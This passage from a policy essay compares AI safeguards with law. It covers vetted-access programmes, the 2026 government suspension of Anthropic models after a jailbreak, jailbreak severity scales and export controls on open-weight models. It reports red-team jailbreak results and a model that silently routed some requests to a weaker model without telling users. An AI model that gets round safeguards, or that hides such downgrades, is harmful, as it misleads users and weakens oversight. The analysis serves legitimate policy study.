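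The case doesn't fully support Sacks's conclusion. GLM-5.2 could read an attack log well enough, so refusing that task protected nobody. That doesn't mean American companies should lift restrictions on developing exploits, where their models were well ahead of the Chinese ones. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. This is easier for a large AI company than for a small hospital.

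### Access for vetted users

A classifier cannot identify the sender from a log of attack commands, but a host can check who its customers are in advance. Under a trusted-access scheme, people who prove their identity and profession get a model with fewer restrictions. In the base-rate example, if half of the 50,000 wrongly blocked requests came from people the host could verify, the host could allow those requests without loosening the classifier for everyone else.

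Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026 and is open only to paying customers. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone can use the company's generally available models to review code or find flaws in their own software, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. Professionals who need to do such work can apply once for their whole organisation. Anthropic decides which level they get and aims to reply within seven business days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days, so a company that applied at the start of a similar attack might not get an answer until it was over.

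Anthropic worked with the US government to set up a similar programme for biologists for Mythos 5.1, and has enrolled the first participants. Only some American organisations can use the model so far, but the company is working with the government to admit others, including some abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* invites organisations to register and says the company will contact those that may be eligible.

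OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A scientist between jobs cannot meet these conditions, even for harmless research, while an established university can do so fairly easily.

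Academics also complain about access in cybersecurity. Hanna Foerster told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The companies' caution is understandable, since a study of attacks may produce a working attack. But these academics can also find weaknesses that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise, so a developer that chooses who gets access has some control over who can criticise it.

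Vetting is better at confirming who people are than what they intend. The users in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, and a state weapons programme could give its staff respectable affiliations. Trusted access probably works best against criminals with no credible employer. Guarding against a hostile government also requires monitoring what approved users do.

### Private rules on what people may ask

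A law against certain kinds of research assistance would be published and would apply to everyone in the same position, and a person accused of breaking it could go to court. A biologist whose questions Fable passes to a weaker model is subject to a rule that one company wrote, and is not entitled to any of these protections.

Anthropic has published detailed explanations of its cyber and biology rules, so the complaint about missing reasons is only partly fair to it. Its worst lapse concerned advanced AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Fable 5 originally downgraded some requests on this subject without telling the user, though Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document. Researchers protested, and the day after the launch the company promised to make every such downgrade visible and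 to give API customers a reason.

Anthropic's apology, reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), gives a practical reason for the original secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. According to the rest of the statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, visible safeguards would also produce more false positives until the classifiers improved, so openness would burden honest users. That is a good reason to keep quiet about how a classifier works, but not to let a researcher believe that a weaker model's answer came from the stronger one.

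The AI-development rule also shows how a company can set rules on matters in which it has a stake. Anthropic said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and software. It also cited its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, a restriction it called standard in the industry. Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI development but let everyone else do so. A rule can serve both the public and the company that wrote it, but outsiders have trouble telling how much each purpose contributed.

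Rights of appeal vary between companies. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support reply told a rejected applicant that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The applicant had tried four or five times because the page kept offering another attempt, and thought Anthropic's process was much clearer. Anthropic's *Identity verification* mentions reviewing appeals. But an appeal to the same company is a weaker protection than a court, particularly for someone whose work the company suspects.

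The scientists whom Anthropic banned in 2026 are the hardest case. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims. That spared possibly innocent people a public accusation, but it also prevented outside scientists from examining the research and judging whether Anthropic had been right. Because the bans are voluntary, a company can also decide to ban nobody. In Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar complains that the public is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

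Defenders of the companies can reply that a business may choose what it sells. Nobody has a right to use Claude, Anthropic cannot fine or imprison a user it turns away, and a chemical supplier that distrusts a customer may refuse an order without a hearing. Users who dislike one company's rules can go to another, as Hugging Face did during its investigation.

The first part of this reply makes a strong case for the company's right to refuse. The second part is weaker, because users can switch most easily when the safeguard achieves least. If another company offers an equally good model without the restriction, honest users lose little, but criminals can switch too. If no equal model exists, the safeguard may prevent real harm, but an honest virologist has no equally good alternative. Hugging Face avoided this problem because it did not need the best model to read a log. Designing a drug may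 well require the best model, and OpenAI also restricts biology.

An AI company is also less like an ordinary seller when a government helps choose its customers. Anthropic developed its biology programme with the US government and is coordinating with it on which organisations may use Mythos 5.1. A public body that restricted access to a research tool on its own would normally have to cite a legal power and give reasons that a court could review. But when the government acts through a company's access programme, a rejected laboratory may not know whether the company or the government rejected it, or where to complain.

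## Whether law would reach what safeguards miss

Law would not necessarily stop the misuse that gets past safeguards. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government used export law to respond to a jailbreak and Anthropic's two newest models went offline worldwide.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and testers soon found weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps. According to the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials after researchers at Amazon, a major investor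 in Anthropic, got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities.

According to the government, Anthropic could have avoided the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which required it to cut off every foreign national. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Officials described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS.

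Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Fable had found vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. In one case it had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

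Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak helped attackers very little. It made the comparison with other models itself, but it also says the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government was right that a fix was possible, since Anthropic later trained one.

The order was poorly suited to the problem. It applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, whatever they used the models for. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable while a French hospital lost it. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The trusted partners defending networks with Mythos 5 lost access too.

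On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government testing. These promises are voluntary, and Bove describes the outcome as a return to the earlier status quo. The government had shut down two models in an evening, but the only fix it obtained was another classifier, which Anthropic had to build.

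### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal authority for the order. Under this Act, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never before sent one that covered every foreign national.

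A jailbreak that finds software flaws has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department may have had another ground, but it did not publish its reasoning. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, questions the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export. A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives text, while the model's weights stay on the server. The department concluded in a 2009 opinion that selling computing power over the internet was a service outside its export rules.

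The Commerce Department could reply that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. Explaining certain technical secrets to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. But this argument would justify restricting only those answers, which is roughly what a classifier does, and not unrelated ones such as tax help for someone in Paris.

No court ruled on these questions, because Anthropic complied and the government then lifted the order. Another company might sue over a similar order, and if a judge suspended it during the case, the jailbreak would remain usable for months.

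Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use. Other developers learn very little from these orders about what they need to fix. A statute like the ones before Congress could give a regulator clear authority to block a model, but the regulator would still have to decide which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify blocking it.

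### Rating a jailbreak

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to make that decision. Anthropic worked on its July draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and CNAS had proposed a rival scheme a week before. Each has four criteria, and the two sets overlap a good deal.

| What the criterion measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks |
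| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How many people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Under Anthropic's draft, the assessor adds up a jailbreak's four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a level 4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a level 1. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or because the developer had no quick fix.

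Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. Suppose every criterion runs from 0 to 4. A public jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools, but works on everything at the first try, might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret one that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, after some effort, might score 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10. The second could do far more damage if the people who know it are hostile. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because the secret jailbreak would then score zero. The power to raise a rating is therefore important, but it restores some of the discretion the scale was supposed to limit.

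CNAS's depth criterion would be a useful addition. The UK institute's jailbreak became more serious over two days, as it went from single answers to sequences of actions, and a scale should reflect that. CNAS also ties the rating to a range of responses, from fixing the individual jailbreak, to restricting access to people with a verified identity, to ending public access. An official using this range in June might have started by setting a deadline for the fix.

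Either scheme would have directed both sides to the most important question in June, which was whether other public models could do the same thing. According to Anthropic's results, the jailbreak provided no capability gain, so Anthropic's scale would have put it at level 0. But Anthropic would have been grading a failure of its own product. Under the CNAS scheme, the government's AI testers and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models.

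*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a newer scale that considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The scale is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS is a good precedent for turning a technical scale into a legal duty. In 2019 a federal directive gave US agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and 30 days to fix flaws rated one level less severe. A statute could set similar deadlines for jailbreaks, so developers would know in advance what the government expects.

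The same jailbreak matters more on a more dangerous model, so regulators would also need a way to rate how dangerous models are. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal bases this approach on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and would give the agencies six months to do the work. That seems optimistic, given how much trouble developers have had measuring what their models can do in biology.

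### What export controls can do about open-weight models

Export controls cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people already have, but Khawam argues that the controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

Law would be most effective before a model's release, while one American company holds all the copies, because a licence requirement could then prevent publication altogether. Current law mostly does not require a licence at that stage, because US export rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain. The January 2025 rule on model weights had the same exemption.

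Ending the exemption might lead to a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion. A developer could try the same argument for model weights, but the claim would be weaker because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand them. Restricting American open models might also push governments, universities and start-ups in other countries towards Chinese ones, as an August article in Just Security argues.

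Controls on chips work earlier still, by making it harder for a foreign developer to train a capable model. They do very little to prevent tampering, which takes little computing power. Running a very large model takes more. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy about 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that many, but anybody could rent them for $54 an hour, assuming a price of $3 per chip. The company that rents out the chips is therefore in a better position to stop misuse than the company that exports them. If selling computing power over the internet is a service, as the 2009 opinion held, export rules may not cover the rental.

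Hosting companies, which can add classifiers and monitor customers, are the remaining chokepoint. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't work and relying more on the firms that provide access, which it says are often best placed to act. Some proposals in Washington are much harsher. A Lawfare article describes a push to make companies liable for merely hosting Chinese models, and reports that Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table".

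A ban on hosting Chinese models would send customers to hosts abroad, which may keep no records that American police can obtain. If hosts had to monitor their customers instead, more customers would stay on monitored servers. Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. It also reports that officials had suggested the curbs in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, which may explain why the measures are so poorly suited to preventing misuse.

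The United States cannot require a licence from a Chinese company that publishes its own model from China. Export controls apply only to what crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, so they do not cover an American who uses an American host to defraud other Americans. Just Security made this point about domestic misuse in an article on open models, and added that the controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

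### Safeguards and law, function by function

The suspension mostly concerned prevention, the first of the six functions of misuse law. The table compares what safeguards and law can do about each function, assuming a legislature passes reasonable laws and enforces them.

| Function | Safeguards on hosted models | Law on hosted models | Safeguards on open-weight models | Law on open-weight models |
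|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Block most requests at once | Requires safeguards or orders a shutdown | Last until somebody removes them | Stops domestic releases; restricts materials |
| Detect it | Logs and account monitoring | Requires hosts to report | None on a private machine | Police work after a complaint |
| Deter people | Slightly | Penalties, more credible with logs | Slightly | Penalties, less credible without logs |
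| Attribute and punish | Account records | Warrants and trials | Very little | Seized computers and trials |
| Compensate victims | No | Damages | No | Damages, if anybody can pay |
| Bind every developer | No | Developers within its jurisdiction | No | The same, but only before release |

Law prevents misuse of hosted models mainly through safeguards. A court can order a company to block a kind of request, but the company needs a classifier that can recognise such requests. Without one, it can only leave the model running or switch it off for everybody.

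Safeguards also need legal backing, because some developers neglect them. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that in FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. One jailbreak, already public for the previous version, still worked unchanged. A legal deadline might have forced a fix, but US law has little power over a Chinese developer. EU law has more if DeepSeek wants European customers.

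Law can also hinder prevention. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, an engineer checking that a classifier blocks controlled information about a pathogen may have to show that information to colleagues, which can require an export licence if one of them is a foreign national. A legislature that wanted better safeguards would need to exempt such testing.

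Police can hardly ever detect misuse of a hosted model themselves, so they depend on the host's records. US law lets investigators require an online provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, but they must first know which account to name. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. If a victim discovers a break-in after two months, the attacker's conversations with the model may be gone unless Anthropic had already flagged the account. A law requiring longer retention would help investigators but somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

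Developers share some of what they detect. *FMF Information Sharing*, from the Frontier Model Forum, describes a voluntary March 2025 agreement under which member companies exchange information about jailbreaks, threats and worrying capabilities. Even so, in June a chief executive's phone calls to the Treasury still played a large part in alerting the government to a jailbreak. Researchers in general still lacked a safe and reliable way to report one, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August. Anthropic opened a public reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable after the suspension. A statute could protect people who report jailbreaks in good faith to any developer, while a company cannot promise that protection for reports made to its competitors.

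If someone misuses an open-weight model on a private computer, detection starts when a victim complains, a bank flags a payment or a DNA supplier reports an order.

Deterrence depends on both the penalty and the chance of conviction. In a simple model, a hacker goes ahead only if the expected gain is more than

*qF* + *c*

where *q* is the chance of conviction, *F* is how bad the punishment would be in money terms, and *c* is the cost of getting past the safeguards. Suppose that *F* is $200,000 and *q* is 1%, so the expected punishment is $2,000. FAR.AI put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58, which adds almost nothing. If account monitoring raised *q* to 5%, the expected punishment would rise to $10,000. Monitoring that never blocked a single request could therefore deter more people than the refusals do, but only because courts can act on the records.

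A hacker with a private copy of an AI model still faces the 1% chance of punishment. Legislators could in theory compensate by making the punishment five times as severe, but criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Neither likelihood nor severity works well as a deterrent for a government's own hackers or a terrorist who expects to die.

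Prosecutors have to connect an account to a person before they can punish anyone. The June order showed that Anthropic could not reliably establish its users' nationality in real time, so it may not know who they are either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. Identity checks introduced for export law would also help police trace a fraudster, although they would burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong. An open-weight model requires no account, but if police seize the right computer, it may hold the criminal's prompts, the altered model and all of the model's output.

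Compensation depends least on safeguards, since only law gives a victim a right to payment. Safeguards still have some influence because the criminal often cannot pay, so the victim may sue the developer, and a court then has to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that courts face more uncertainty about liability while there are no agreed standards. A severity rating would help them judge a developer's response to a jailbreak. For example, a developer would have a good defence if it fixed a level 1 jailbreak in a week, but a poor one if it left a level 4 open for a month.

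Someone harmed through the misuse of an altered open-weight model is less likely to be compensated. The person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous, the person who used the model may have no money, and the developer may be in another country. Legislators could set up a public fund for such victims, but taxpayers or AI companies would have to finance it.

The leading AI companies are trying to create a private body that might bind developers without a statute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are considering a self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. But the financial body gets much of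 its power from a federal law that requires most brokers to join, and a developer with weak safeguards could stay out of the AI version if membership is optional.

A legislature could make membership compulsory for every developer in its jurisdiction, but it could not require safeguards that nobody knows how to build. For hosted models, it could require roughly the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI already run. A rule that open-weight models must keep refusing harmful requests after adversarial fine-tuning would currently ban the release of any capable open-weight model, because no published method achieves this.
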